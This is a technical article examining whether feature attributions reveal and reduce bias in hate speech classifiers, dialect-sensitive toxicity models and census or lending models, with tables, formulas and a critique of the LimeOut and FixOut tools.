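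When asked directly, Qwen flagged only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, all predictions of toxicity. These had lower individual unfairness on average than the ones it did not flag. It did slightly better when it picked words. GPT-OSS-120B was better at the direct question, but not at picking words. For comparison, the researchers flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores, and concluded that attributions reveal bias more reliably than either judge. Both judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current frontier models. Qwen's failure is still a reason not to ask a small model to audit its own answers.

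### Attributions did not pick the fairest model

In the second task, the auditor chooses the model with the least individual unfairness from several candidates. Each encoder had seven candidates, the ordinary model and the six debiased ones. Each decoder had four, all the same model with different prompts. Wang and colleagues ranked the candidates by their average absolute reliance on identity words on a validation set, which for Civil Comments had 500 comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion. They then compared this ranking with the candidates' average individual unfairness on the test set.

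They scored the rankings in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $j$ and there are $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A perfect match gives 1 and a completely reversed order gives −1. With four models, swapping two adjacent models gives 0.8. The other score depends only on where the auditor's ranking puts the fairest model. It is 1 for first place, one half for second, one third for third, and so on. Its average over repeated trials is the mean reciprocal rank. A random order would get 0.37 on average with seven models and 0.52 with four.

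Each setting has only a few models to rank. Even useless scores would put four models in the right order by chance once in 24 attempts on average, so a high rank correlation in a single setting is weak evidence. The researchers repeated the exercise with six random validation sets for encoders and three for decoders. This reduces the noise from the choice of comments but doesn't add models, so a method is better judged by whether it does well across settings.

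No attribution method consistently matched a simple baseline, the average individual unfairness on the validation set, which an auditor can measure by swapping the identity words. The L2 gradient ranked the BERT models well for race and religion, and occlusion ranked the Qwen3-4B prompts well for gender and religion. But the baseline had a rank correlation of 1 for the decoders in the main results, and it also had the best mean reciprocal rank. It has an advantage because it is the same quantity that the researchers measured on the test set, but an auditor can use it too. Wang and colleagues recommend against choosing models by attribution.

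They suggest that the two tasks gave different results because debiasing changes how a model behaves, and with it the attributions. Within one model, the same function produces all the scores, so a higher score is likely to mean more reliance. The same score may mean different things in an ordinary model and a debiased one.

Suppose a comment calls for expelling a group, and a model gives it a toxicity score of 0.80 whichever group it names. With the group's name masked, the comment no longer attacks anyone and scores 0.30. Individual unfairness is zero, but the occlusion score of the identity word is 0.50. The model relies heavily on whether the comment names a group, as it probably should, but not on which group it names. Counterfactual augmentation trains a model towards this behaviour. An attribution audit could therefore rank this model as less fair than one that relies less on identity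 words but treats the groups differently. The same reasoning applies to the L2 norm of the gradient, which reflects the model's sensitivity to changes in every direction, including those that don't lead to another group's name.

The decoders need a slightly different explanation. Their parameters were the same under all four prompts, so the prompt must have changed the scores. Attention weights, for example, add up to one over all the text that the model reads. A prompt with worked examples is longer, so less attention may be left for the identity words in the comment, whether or not the model has become fairer.

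Wang and colleagues also tried to predict group disparities. They used the difference between groups in average reliance to predict the accuracy disparity, and the same difference among positive or negative predictions to predict the disparities in false positives and false negatives, respectively. The rankings were no better than chance. But disparities measured directly on the validation set did not predict the test results better than chance either, so the failure is not specific to attributions.

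The validation sets were probably too small to compare such models on group disparities. If a set contains 60 toxic comments for each of two groups and the model misses about half of them, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 9 percentage points. That is larger than the rise from 10.04 to 18.45 that followed counterfactual augmentation in BERT. An auditor would need a much larger set of labelled comments, with or without attributions.

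## Hate speech classifiers trained to ignore identity words

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with an attribution penalty, which lowers the scores that an auditor would later read, and repeated part of their audit on these models. Occlusion and most of the L2 scores still identified the more biased predictions, but attention and integrated gradients often became much worse at this. The occlusion and L2 results are encouraging for an auditor who wants to rank one model's predictions by bias. They do not show that a model with low scores is fair, and they cover only the bias that identity words carry.

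In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to stop hate speech classifiers from flagging harmless comments just because they contained a word such as "gay" or "black". They used attributions to detect this bias in BERT, then added a penalty based on the attributions to the training to reduce it.

### The penalty

Wang and colleagues train on a sum of two losses:

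$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{debias}}, \qquad L_{\text{debias}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|a_j\|$$

The task loss is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In the debiasing loss, $m$ is the number of identity words in the comment and $\|a_j\|$ is the size of the attribution on identity word $j$. The weight of the debiasing loss relative to the task loss is $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, this is ordinary training, and if $\alpha$ is very large, training lowers the attribution scores at the expense of accuracy. The penalty uses the average score over the identity words, whereas sensitive token reliance uses the largest, but the two are the same when a comment contains only one identity word.

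For methods that give each word a vector, the size is the vector's L2 norm or its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). Wang and colleagues treat the L1 penalty as the counterpart of the mean score, but it is stricter than a penalty on the mean because positive and negative entries cannot cancel. For occlusion, the researchers masked all the identity words at once and penalised the change in the predicted probability.

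The training algorithm has to differentiate the penalty, so the researchers could not use DeepLift, DecompX or KernelSHAP for it. Integrated gradients were possible but took a lot of computation, so the researchers used them only for race in BERT.

They chose $\alpha$ from five values between 0.01 and 100, or between 0.002 and 0.01 for occlusion, which is more sensitive to it. The winner was the value with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy $A$ and fairness $100 - U$ on the validation set, where $U$ is one of the four unfairness measures:

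$$H = \frac{2A(100 - U)}{A + (100 - U)}$$

An ordinary BERT model with an accuracy of 78.97 and an individual unfairness of 3.64 scores 86.8 under this rule. Around these values, one point of accuracy counts about as much as one and a half points of unfairness, so the rule favours accurate models. It is an imperfect safeguard, because a model that gave every comment the same answer would have no individual unfairness and would match the ordinary model's 86.8 if 76.7% of the comments had that answer as their label.

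The researchers made this choice separately for each unfairness measure, so one penalty can produce up to four different models. The figures for different measures may therefore describe different classifiers, and a developer who deploys only one may not get all the improvements.

### What the penalty did to the bias

The integrated gradients results for race on Civil Comments show how uneven the effect can be. Each figure in the penalty columns comes from the model selected for that measure, and lower is better.

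| Measure | Ordinary BERT | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disparity | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| False positive disparity | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| False negative disparity | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

With the L1 penalty, the gap between the groups in missed toxic comments fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points. The gap in wrongly flagged comments rose from 1.04 to 3.34 points, even though the researchers had considered this gap when selecting the model. Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 1.25 points.

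Two pairs of results in the source are identical to two decimals, which may be a copying error. With the L1 penalty, the results for accuracy disparity and false positive disparity match, as does the accuracy of the selected models. With the L2 penalty, the same is true of accuracy disparity and false negative disparity. The main pattern does not depend on the duplicated results, because neither the drop to 2.14 nor the L2 penalty's rise to 3.67 is among them.

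Individual unfairness, the measure closest to what the penalty targets, fell by only about 0.7 points. The two ordinary BERT models that Wang and colleagues report for this task, one here and one in their main comparison, already differ by about half a point (3.64 and 3.17), so integrated gradients may have done very little to reduce individual unfairness.

Other penalties did better. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa this way on both data sets, and report that the false negative disparity fell consistently and substantially for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness also fell for race, and all the group disparities fell for religion. Wang and colleagues recommend input times gradient with the L2 norm and the attention-based penalties as the most robust choices.

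Swapping identity words in the training data (counterfactual augmentation) seems to reduce individual unfairness more than penalizing attributions does. In a smaller experiment on combining methods, the results imply an average unfairness for race of 1.47 with the L1 penalty on input times gradient, 2.76 with the L2 penalty, and 0.55 with counterfactual augmentation. The differences for gender were small because there was little unfairness to remove.

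The reason may be that the penalty is less selective. Augmentation still lets the model detect that a comment names a group, while the penalty discourages even that. Under a heavy penalty, the model has to identify attacks on groups some other way or it will make mistakes.

Combining the methods reduced unfairness further. For race, it fell to 0.001 with the L1 penalty and augmentation, and to 0.000 with the L1 penalty and group-class balance. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracies for the combinations, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is real.

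### The repeated audit

The researchers audited the BERT models that they had trained to reduce race bias on Civil Comments and selected for low individual unfairness. They recalculated each attribution method's fairness correlation and compared it with the same method's correlation on the ordinary model, where the highest correlation had been above 0.6.

The correlation changed little, and in some cases rose, for occlusion, with or without its sign, and for the L2 versions of the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLift. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods remain reliable for revealing bias in penalty-trained models. The correlation also changed little for the mean versions of the gradient and DeepLift, but it had been only 0.06 before, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

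Attention-based scores got much worse, particularly on models trained with an attention-based penalty. Integrated gradients got worse on models trained with a gradient-based penalty. So it matters whether the auditor uses the same kind of score that the developer penalised. But L2 gradient scores and occlusion held up, even though some of the penalties targeted gradients and occlusion.

Attention is probably so fragile because each layer of a transformer mixes information between tokens. After a few layers, the vectors for the neighbouring words also contain information about the identity word, so the model can pay little attention to the word "Muslim" and still use it by attending to its neighbours. Occlusion prevents both direct and indirect use of the word because it removes the word before the model reads the comment.

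Integrated gradients may also fail because a gradient penalty flattens the model around the training comments, but not necessarily along the path from the baseline to those comments. The score then comes mostly from artificial inputs partway along the path, which don't correspond to any possible text. The model's behavior on these inputs may have little to do with how its output changes when one group's name replaces another's. This explanation is a guess, and checking it would require examining the gradients along the path.

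As described at the start, a model's output could be flat around each group's name and still jump between names, so plain gradients could miss the unfairness. If the training had produced many such models, the L2 gradient should have lost its correlation with unfairness, but the correlation mostly held. This is some evidence that ordinary penalty training does not produce such models by itself, though a developer trying to deceive the auditor might still build one.

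The audit is narrow, covering only one type of model (BERT, from 2018), one type of bias and one data set. The training experiments also covered RoBERTa, gender, religion and the Jigsaw comments, but neither they nor the audit included larger language models. The agreement between the surviving methods is also weaker support than it looks, because the L2 versions of the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLift had almost the same correlations on the ordinary model and probably measure much the same thing. It is perhaps better to say that the audit found two reliable methods, L2 gradients and occlusion, than five.

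The models also still had some bias for the audit to detect. The integrated gradients models, for instance, kept about 80% of the ordinary model's individual unfairness. On conventionally debiased models, the correlations were lowest where little unfairness remained, and a more effective penalty could also lead to low correlations. The combined methods left the least individual unfairness, so they would be the obvious test of this, but this audit did not include them.

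### Why the ranking can survive while an alarm fails

Training with a penalty can push reliance scores below a fixed limit without changing the fairness correlation, because the correlation does not depend on the size of the scores. Suppose an auditor has five predictions and flags any reliance score of 0.1 or more. If the penalty divides every score by ten without changing what the model does, the correlation stays the same, but the auditor no longer flags scores that were originally between 0.1 and 1.

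| Prediction | Individual unfairness | Reliance before | Reliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm flags predictions 1, 2 and 3 before the training and none afterwards. The correlation between reliance and unfairness is exactly 1 in both cases.

A moderation team that reviews the three highest scores would correctly pick the same comments from both models. A regulator with a fixed limit of 0.1 would fail the first model and pass the second. An auditor who compares averages would also prefer the second model, although both models have an average unfairness of 4 points.

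Wang and colleagues report correlations for their penalty-trained models, but not the size of the scores. Their experiment therefore supports the moderation team but gives the regulator very little information. Testing whether a fixed limit still works would require comparing how far the scores fell with how far the unfairness fell. If both halved, the limit would still correspond to the same level of unfairness.

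An auditor can recalibrate the alarm for each model by swapping the identity words in a sample of comments and measuring how much unfairness corresponds to a given reliance score. In the example, a score of 0.1 corresponds to 2 points of unfairness before the training and 20 points afterwards, so the alarm threshold would have to drop from 0.1 to 0.01. But the regulator would then depend on the swaps to decide what counts as a high score.

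Occlusion is a partial exception, because its size has a fixed relation to individual unfairness. Let $p_A$ be the model's probability for a comment about group A, $p_B$ the probability after a swap to group B, and $p_0$ the probability with the group's name masked. Both versions become the same text once the name is gone, so

$$|p_A - p_B| \le |p_A - p_0| + |p_B - p_0|$$

The left side is the individual unfairness for two groups, and the right side is the sum of the two occlusion scores. If both scores are at most 0.05, the unfairness is at most 10 points. If the score for the swapped version is also 0.05, Prediction 1 in the table is exactly at this limit after training. Training could not have divided both versions' occlusion scores by twenty and left the unfairness at 10 points.

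A penalty on occlusion must therefore reduce individual unfairness if it brings the scores close to zero for comments about every group. Attention and gradients at a single point have no similar guarantee, so occlusion is the safest choice for an auditor who must use a threshold. But a limit of 0.1 on both scores still allows 20 points of unfairness, and ruling out more than 3 points would require a limit of 0.015. The guarantee also requires a score for the swapped comment, and an auditor who has made the swap can compare the two predictions directly.

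### The disagreement with earlier work

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You shouldn't trust me*, found that low attribution on a sensitive feature does not reliably show that a model is fair. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic, for different reasons, that penalties can reduce bias and that attributions can find the bias that remains.

Wang and colleagues think their method likely reduced bias because they chose $\alpha$ for fairness as well as accuracy, whereas the earlier work considered accuracy alone. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. Many values of $\alpha$ may produce equally accurate models with low scores, but only some of those models will be fairer, and a developer who never measures fairness has no reason to end up with one of them. One could test this directly by choosing $\alpha$ for accuracy alone on the same comments and checking whether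 the improvements disappear.

Even if this explanation is right, a low score is no more informative to an auditor outside the company. The improvement comes from measuring fairness and keeping the models that do well, and the auditor cannot tell from the score whether the developer did that. If anything, the explanation supports the earlier warning, since it implies that the same penalty can produce a low score with or without fairness, depending on the developer's aim. The two disparities that rose with integrated gradients did so even though the models were chosen for fairness.

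Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier analysis of finding bias looked only at the size of the attributions, not at how they relate to a measure of fairness. This seems to be the better explanation, and it removes most of the disagreement. The five predictions above show that both findings can hold for the same model, because the scores can be uniformly low while their ranking is still perfect. The newer result is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants to know where to look for bias in a model, but the older one is the better guide for deciding whether the model is acceptable.

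The two reasons also leave open the case of a developer who tunes a penalty to get past an audit. Wang and colleagues tuned their penalties to make models fairer, so their audit concerns developers who were honestly trying to remove bias. A developer trying to get past an audit would choose differently, perhaps using a much larger $\alpha$ or penalizing whichever score the regulator had announced. The heavy losses for attention under an attention penalty suggest that if the regulator had announced attention, that score could be of little use.

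### Reliance and unfairness look at the same words

A high fairness correlation is less impressive given how its two quantities, reliance and individual unfairness, are computed. A comment consists of its identity words $w$ and everything else, $z$. Reliance is computed by scoring $w$ and individual unfairness by swapping $w$, and $z$ stays the same in both. If the model ignores $w$ completely but reacts to a dialect or a topic in $z$, individual unfairness and the occlusion score are zero for every comment, as they were for the lender that looked only at postcodes.

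The correlation thus shows that attributions can stand in for a swap test, with the same blind spot. For two groups, the swap test takes one extra run of the model per comment. Occlusion, which held up best under the penalty, also takes one extra run if the auditor masks only one identity word, so it saves no computing time. Masking every word in turn takes far longer. Wang and colleagues measured 0.33 seconds per comment for BERT, compared with about 0.03 for a gradient.

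Attributions would have an advantage if they could find bias through words the auditor had not thought to list. The experiment with a reduced word list comes closest to testing this. In the previous experiments, reliance on a few pronouns predicted gender bias almost as well as reliance on a long list. Wang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on only those pronouns. This reduced bias slightly less than penalizing the full list, but preserved accuracy slightly better.

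Penalties raise the concern that the model will rely on unlisted words instead of the listed ones. If the model had moved its bias from "she" to "mother" or "waitress", unfairness on the long list should have stayed high. The effect was small, which suggests that most of the bias did not move this way. Perhaps the model represents these words so similarly that training on a few affects the others.

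However, the test used gender on Civil Comments, where the ordinary BERT model's average unfairness was only 0.66 points, so there was little bias to change. The repeated audit, which used models trained to reduce race bias, did not include this test. Nobody has therefore shown that a short list still finds biased predictions in those models. An auditor who used the same short list as the developer would be in the worst position, because the training lowered the scores of exactly those words. Even the long list contains only words that state a gender, so the test addresses gaps in the list but not bias from words that don't state an identity.

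Haque, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, give an example of what such a list would miss. They describe a classifier that has learned not to react to "Muslim" but still flags a harmless sentence because it contains the word "quran". They call this indirect bias. To look for it without a list, they train a helper model to guess the group from the text, for instance the gender of a book reviewer. They take the words with the most attention in the classifier, $T_f$, and in the helper model, $T_g$, and measure how far the two sets overlap:

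$$J = \frac{|T_f \cap T_g|}{|T_f \cup T_g|}$$

They repeat this for different shares of the text's words and take the area under the resulting curve. An area near 1 means the classifier and the helper model attend to the same words. If both picked their words at random, the area would be about 0.39.

The table shows some of their results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For hate speech, the gap is the percentage-point difference between groups in the share of hateful comments that the model catches. For book reviews, it is the difference between groups in the share of reviews that the model rates as positive. Resampling balances the training data. The adversarial method, described earlier, uses a second model that is trained to infer the group. The overlap penalty applies when the classifier attends to the same words as the helper model.

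| Task | Training | Accuracy (%) | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, race | Ordinary | 94.5 | 18.1 | 0.72 |
| | Resampling | 94.0 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| | Resampling and overlap penalty | 91.6 | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| Book reviews, gender | Ordinary | 92.1 | 18.7 | 0.72 |
| | Adversarial | 74.8 | 8.0 | 0.71 |
| | Adversarial and overlap penalty | 72.5 | 8.1 | 0.51 |

The book reviews illustrate the blind spot. Most contain no word that gives the reviewer's gender, so an audit of identity words would have almost nothing to score. Yet the ordinary model's predictions differ by 18.7 points between women and men. The gap is not necessarily unfair, since the women in this data set did write more positive reviews, by about 20 points.

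In the hate speech data, resampling closed nearly all of the gap but did not change the overlap. The overlap penalty then greatly lowered the overlap, but the gap grew by about two points. Haque and colleagues consider a high overlap a form of bias even when outcomes are equal, because the model still decides individual cases from words associated with the group. Even on that view, the low overlap after the penalty is weak evidence that the model has stopped doing so. The overlap measure is based on attention, which the penalty trained, and in the audit by Wang and colleagues such training degraded attention more than any other score.

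### Dialect

Dialect is the best-documented way a hate speech classifier can disadvantage a group when the text contains no identity words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used data sets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five annotated tweet data sets and found that all five flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than Standard American English.

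*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular toxicity model, still scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". The bias also extends to reward models, which score answers during the training of large language models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average when the text was in African American Language.

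In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attribution penalty could reduce racial bias. They applied Kennedy and colleagues' method, with occlusion scores, to a BERT model trained on tweets. They hoped this would help the model read certain terms in context, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed and an expression that serves as a kind of pronoun in African American English. The penalised models still reproduced the racial bias in the data, as did models trained with a second method that directly reduces the difference in false positive rates.

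Their figures suggest that the labels are the reason. In one of the data sets, annotators had labelled 84% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 26% of those in Standard American English. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would let through 16% of the African American English tweets and 74% of the Standard American English ones, a ratio of 0.22. Halevy and colleagues treat any ratio below 0.8 as bias. The penalty can make the model rely less on particular words, but the task loss still rewards it for agreeing with the annotators, and the rest of the sentence contains many other signs of the dialect.

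Biased labels also make it hard to measure progress. In another of the data sets, only 2.5% of the 502 test tweets in African American English were labeled harmless. That is about 13 tweets, so misclassifying one more raises the false positive rate by about 8 percentage points. An auditor who trusted the labels could easily mistake noise for an improvement, and would count many harmless tweets as correctly flagged. Sap and colleagues had found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect, so at least some of the labels are probably wrong.

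Methods other than attribution penalties also have this difficulty. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce a model's dependence on particular words or on dialect, but the debiased models still flagged certain dialects disproportionately. When they reduced the model's dependence on swear words, its false positive rate on tweets with harmless mentions of a minority rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, so the model may have relied on another cue instead.

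Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had a language model translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into the majority dialect, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if the classifier judged its translation to be harmless. A model trained on the new labels showed less dialectal and racial bias. An auditor could extend the swap test in the same way, by translating a whole comment and comparing the two predictions. Mire and colleagues compared reward models on paired texts in much this way. Such a test depends on the quality of the translations, but it doesn't require a list of words.

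Halevy and colleagues substantially reduced the bias in another way, with little effect on accuracy. When the general model labels a tweet toxic, a dialect detector checks whether it is in African American English. If so, a classifier trained on that dialect makes the final decision. The decision then depends openly on dialect, which is closely linked to race, so an audit that penalised any such dependence would count the remedy against the model.

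## Lending and census models with the protected attribute removed

If a developer deletes the sensitive column from a table of loan applicants and retrains the model, the new model will always pass an audit that looks only at that column's attribution. The disparity between groups may remain, depending on what can be inferred about the sensitive attribute from the other columns. In experiments on census data, deleting the column at most halved the gap in favourable predictions, and in one case did not reduce it.

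### Deleting sex or race from census data

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) used three data sets from US census surveys to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Adult data set is a benchmark from 1994 with 48,842 people. The other two date from 2023 and cover 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, first with all the columns and then without sex or without race.

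The table shows the gaps in percentage points before and after deletion, calculated as men minus women or White minus Black. A positive is a prediction of high earnings, so the true positive rate is the share of high earners whom the model classifies as high earners.

| Data set | Deleted column | Favourable predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 16.5 → 15.2 | 9.3 → 6.3 | 8.4 → 7.5 |
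| Adult | Race | 9.9 → 10.2 | 11.2 → 1.6 | 2.5 → 4.2 |
| California | Sex | 10.8 → 6.4 | 4.0 → 0.1 | 6.4 → 1.7 |
| California | Race | 13.7 → 12.4 | 5.5 → 5.1 | 7.4 → 5.3 |
| Louisiana | Sex | 25.6 → 12.9 | 19.5 → 4.3 | 14.3 → 2.9 |
| Louisiana | Race | 26.1 → 15.5 | 20.7 → 4.1 | 13.0 → 5.0 |

Accuracy fell by less than three points in every case. Every gap shrank in the two newer data sets, and the gap in true positives between the sexes almost disappeared in California. In Adult, deleting sex removed only 1.3 points of the 16.5-point gap, similar to the small drop Begley and colleagues found in their census model. Deleting race from Adult slightly increased two of the three gaps. The third fell from 11.2 to 1.6 points, but it had not been statistically significant before, so the fall may be noise.

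The result for the Adult data set probably differed because Adult has a column called "relationship", with values such as "husband". This column reveals the sex of many married people, and the newer data sets don't include it. Papanikou and colleagues found that sex was highly correlated with marital status, relationship and occupation in Adult, but mainly with occupation in the other two data sets. After they deleted sex from Adult, the attributions for marital status and relationship rose, and those columns gave men the advantage that the sex column had given them before.

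An auditor could have noticed this shift by reading the attributions of the remaining columns. But a deleted column has an attribution of zero in every model, so an auditor who checked only sex would have given the same score to three models with gaps of 15.2, 6.4 and 12.9 points.

### How far the attribution methods agreed

Papanikou and colleagues used SHAP and two methods that work differently. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs:

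$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\left[f(z) - g(z)\right]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the copy $z$. Closer copies get more weight, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the linear model $g$ simple, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. The other method, DiCE, searches for a small change to a person's features that would reverse the prediction. The researchers counted how often each feature had to change.

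The LIME and SHAP audits compared the sensitive column's average attribution between groups before the column was deleted. Each audit used 100 people per group with favourable predictions, or 50 in Louisiana. A positive difference means that the column favoured men or White people.

| Data set and column | Gap in favourable predictions | LIME difference | SHAP difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
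| California, sex | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| Adult, race | 9.9 | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| California, race | 13.7 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Louisiana, race | 26.1 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

LIME and SHAP both gave the largest differences for Louisiana, which had the largest gaps. The LIME differences put the three models in the same order as their gaps for both sex and race. With SHAP, Adult and California swapped places for sex. Three models are too few to conclude much.

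The negative SHAP difference for race in Adult suggests that the race column helped Black people, although White people received more favourable predictions. This could be correct if other columns produced the gap and the race column partly offset it. Deleting race did widen the gap, from 9.9 to 10.2 points, but so small a change could easily be chance, and LIME found almost no effect of race in either direction.

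The DiCE results also suggested bias. Among people with unfavourable predictions in Adult, the share who had to change the sex column was 43 percentage points higher for women than for men. The difference was 16 points in Louisiana and 10 in California. Adult therefore ranked first on DiCE, although Louisiana had a much larger gap.

The way an auditor averages the scores matters too. For $N$ people with attributions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ on a column, the signed and absolute averages are

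$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i|$$

In Adult, the absolute LIME average for sex was almost the same for men and women, which hid that the column mostly counted against women. If every man scored +0.07 and every woman −0.07, both absolute averages would be 0.07, but the signed averages would differ by 0.14. An auditor who wants to know which group a column favours therefore needs a separate signed average for each group, because men's and women's scores would cancel in a signed average over everyone.

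To check the quality of the attributions, Papanikou and colleagues replaced features with their average values, starting with those ranked most important, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. All three methods beat a random ranking on Adult, and they conclude that auditors can trust the explanations to some extent. This is weak evidence for a bias audit because the test covers the whole ranking, not the score for one column. LIME and SHAP both did well on it even though they gave very different results for sex in the same data set. In the hate speech experiments, too, faithful methods were no better at finding bias.

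Papanikou and colleagues repeated the analysis of the remaining columns with another type of model, XGBoost, and with the COMPAS data on reoffending, and reached similar conclusions. But all these models had clear group disparities, so the experiments can't show how often attributions would raise a false alarm about a model that had none.

### LimeOut and FixOut

Some researchers have built attribution audits into tools that test models for fairness and repair those that fail. *LimeOut* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) applies LIME to a varied selection of predictions and combines the results into a list of the ten most important features. A model fails only if the list contains at least two features that the user has marked as sensitive. A random forest trained on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants, therefore passed with one sensitive feature in its top ten.

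When a model fails with $i$ sensitive features on the list, LimeOut trains $i + 1$ new models. Each of the first $i$ leaves out a different sensitive feature, and the last leaves out all of them. LimeOut then averages their predictions to try to preserve accuracy. For a logistic regression on the German credit data, deleting all three sensitive features reduced accuracy from 74.67% to 69%, while the averaged model stayed at 74.67%.

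However, the averaged model can still use the sensitive features. Each one is missing from only two of the $i + 1$ models, so with three sensitive features, half of the models still take sex as an input. Two applicants who differ only in sex may therefore get different predictions.

FixOut, a later version, works with any attribution method that scores features. It can also give the models unequal weights:

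$$w_t = \frac{c_t}{1 + \sum_{u=1}^{i} c_u}, \qquad w_{i+1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{u=1}^{i} c_u}$$

Here $c_t$ is the importance of sensitive feature $t$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The model without that feature has weight $w_t$, and the model without any sensitive features has weight $w_{i+1}$. If the three importances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model without any sensitive features gets half the weight. The models that still use the most important sensitive feature get a combined weight of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under a plain average. This weighting reduces the ensemble's use of that feature but doesn't eliminate it. According to the project's website, FixOut is now part of a startup project, so auditors may see such verdicts in practice.

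The verdicts depend heavily on settings such as how many features are listed and which are marked as sensitive. In *Making ML models fairer through explanations*, Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020) tested LimeOut on models that predict whether a loan is high-priced, using data on 92,793 US home loans. They marked sex, race and ethnicity as sensitive. All four types of model passed with a list of ten features, but three failed with a list of 15. In one of the three, ethnicity ranked ninth and race twelfth. Whether the applicant was over 62 ranked eighth, but it did not count because the researchers had not marked age as sensitive.

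*FixOut* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) audited the same four types of model on the same data, this time using SHAP. All four failed with a list of ten features. In the most accurate model, race ranked third and sex fourth. A lender could therefore have passed or failed depending on whether the auditor chose LIME or SHAP.

Redundant columns can also undermine a rule based on rank. The mortgage data contain pairs of columns that seem to describe the same thing, such as "balloon_payment" and "balloon_payment_desc", both of which ranked above ethnicity. Each extra column that ranks above the sensitive features pushes them further down the list, so a developer might be able to get a model past the audit by adding redundant columns.

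Even repeated runs with the same settings can give different results. In *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (2021), Alves, Amblard and colleagues ran each test 50 times under a stricter rule, which fails a model if even one sensitive feature is on the list. One type of model for the German credit data failed in 33 of 50 runs when the list had ten features and LIME explained randomly chosen applicants, but in only 2 of 50 when the list had about three features on average. In another LIME test on the same data, models failed 38 times when the researchers explained 1% of the applicants and 50 times when they explained 10%.

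The researchers suggest choosing the length of the list automatically. Their algorithm removes features from the bottom until the kurtosis of the scores, a measure of how far a few values stand out from the rest, changes by more than a set limit. They argue that one limit can suit many models and data sets. But the limit still determines how many sensitive features stay on the list, and the calculation doesn't relate it to an amount of bias.

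A pass therefore shows only that, with one attribution method and one sample of predictions, too few of the marked features ranked near the top for the model to fail. It is not evidence about group disparities, and a fail is only weak evidence of them. Alves and colleagues found that most group measures looked fairly good on the mortgage data and on a set of Taiwanese credit card customers, even for the models that had failed.

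The repair lowered the attributions of sensitive features more reliably than it lowered the disparities. *Hybrid processing for algorithmic fairness* (Alves, 2022) compared original and repaired models over 50 runs. On the German credit data, the repair reduced gaps in favourable predictions and true positive rates but not in false positive rates. On the Adult data, it produced no overall improvement, and for logistic regression it worsened the gaps in true positive rates by race and marital status.

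The attributions for one Adult model in the FixOut experiments suggest a reason. The repair shrank the SHAP score of marital status, which the researchers had marked as sensitive, from −2.57 to −0.16. But the relationship feature, which they had not marked, went from 1.15 to −2.49 and became the most important feature. Papanikou and colleagues saw much the same shift after deleting the sex feature.

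Bhargava and colleagues warned that correlated features can preserve the bias, and they write that LimeOut removes such features too. In later versions, the user has to mark them. Alves found no sensitive feature in the Adult data that was highly correlated with a non-sensitive one, but Papanikou and colleagues found that sex was highly correlated with the relationship feature in the same data. The two studies may have used different measures or cut-offs. Either way, a claim that a data set contains no strong proxies is of little use unless the correlations are reported.

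### Two Shapley values for the same applicant

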